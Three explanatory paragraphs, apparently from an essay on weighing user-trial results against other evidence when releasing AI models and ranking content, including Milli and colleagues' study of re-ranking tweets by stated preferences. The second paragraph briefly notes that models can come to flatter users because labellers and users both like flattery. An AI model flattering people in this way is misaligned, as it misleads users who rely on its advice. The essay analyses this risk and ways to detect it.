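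For each kind of task, a developer should write down which evidence takes priority before she sees the results of user trials. Otherwise good trial results will tend to override other evidence, as they did at OpenAI. The company has since committed to blocking a release over concerns about a model's behavior even when user trials look good. Because this rule is explicit, outsiders can criticise it.

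Both sources could be wrong even if the models agree, since labellers may like flattery as much as users do. Asking people some weeks later whether they were glad they followed the advice could help expose a shared error, though their answers would have the usual problems of survey data. Using surveys need not drive users away. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already use survey answers in their rankings and that doing so can make users more likely to return.

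A system can affect people who appear in neither the stated nor the revealed preference data. Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each user's tweets by what the user said they wanted to see. The new timelines contained less anger and hostility overall, but mainly because they left out tweets by the user's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents was about as common as before. Better data on what users say and do would not change that, because the targets of that hostility were not asked what they wanted.
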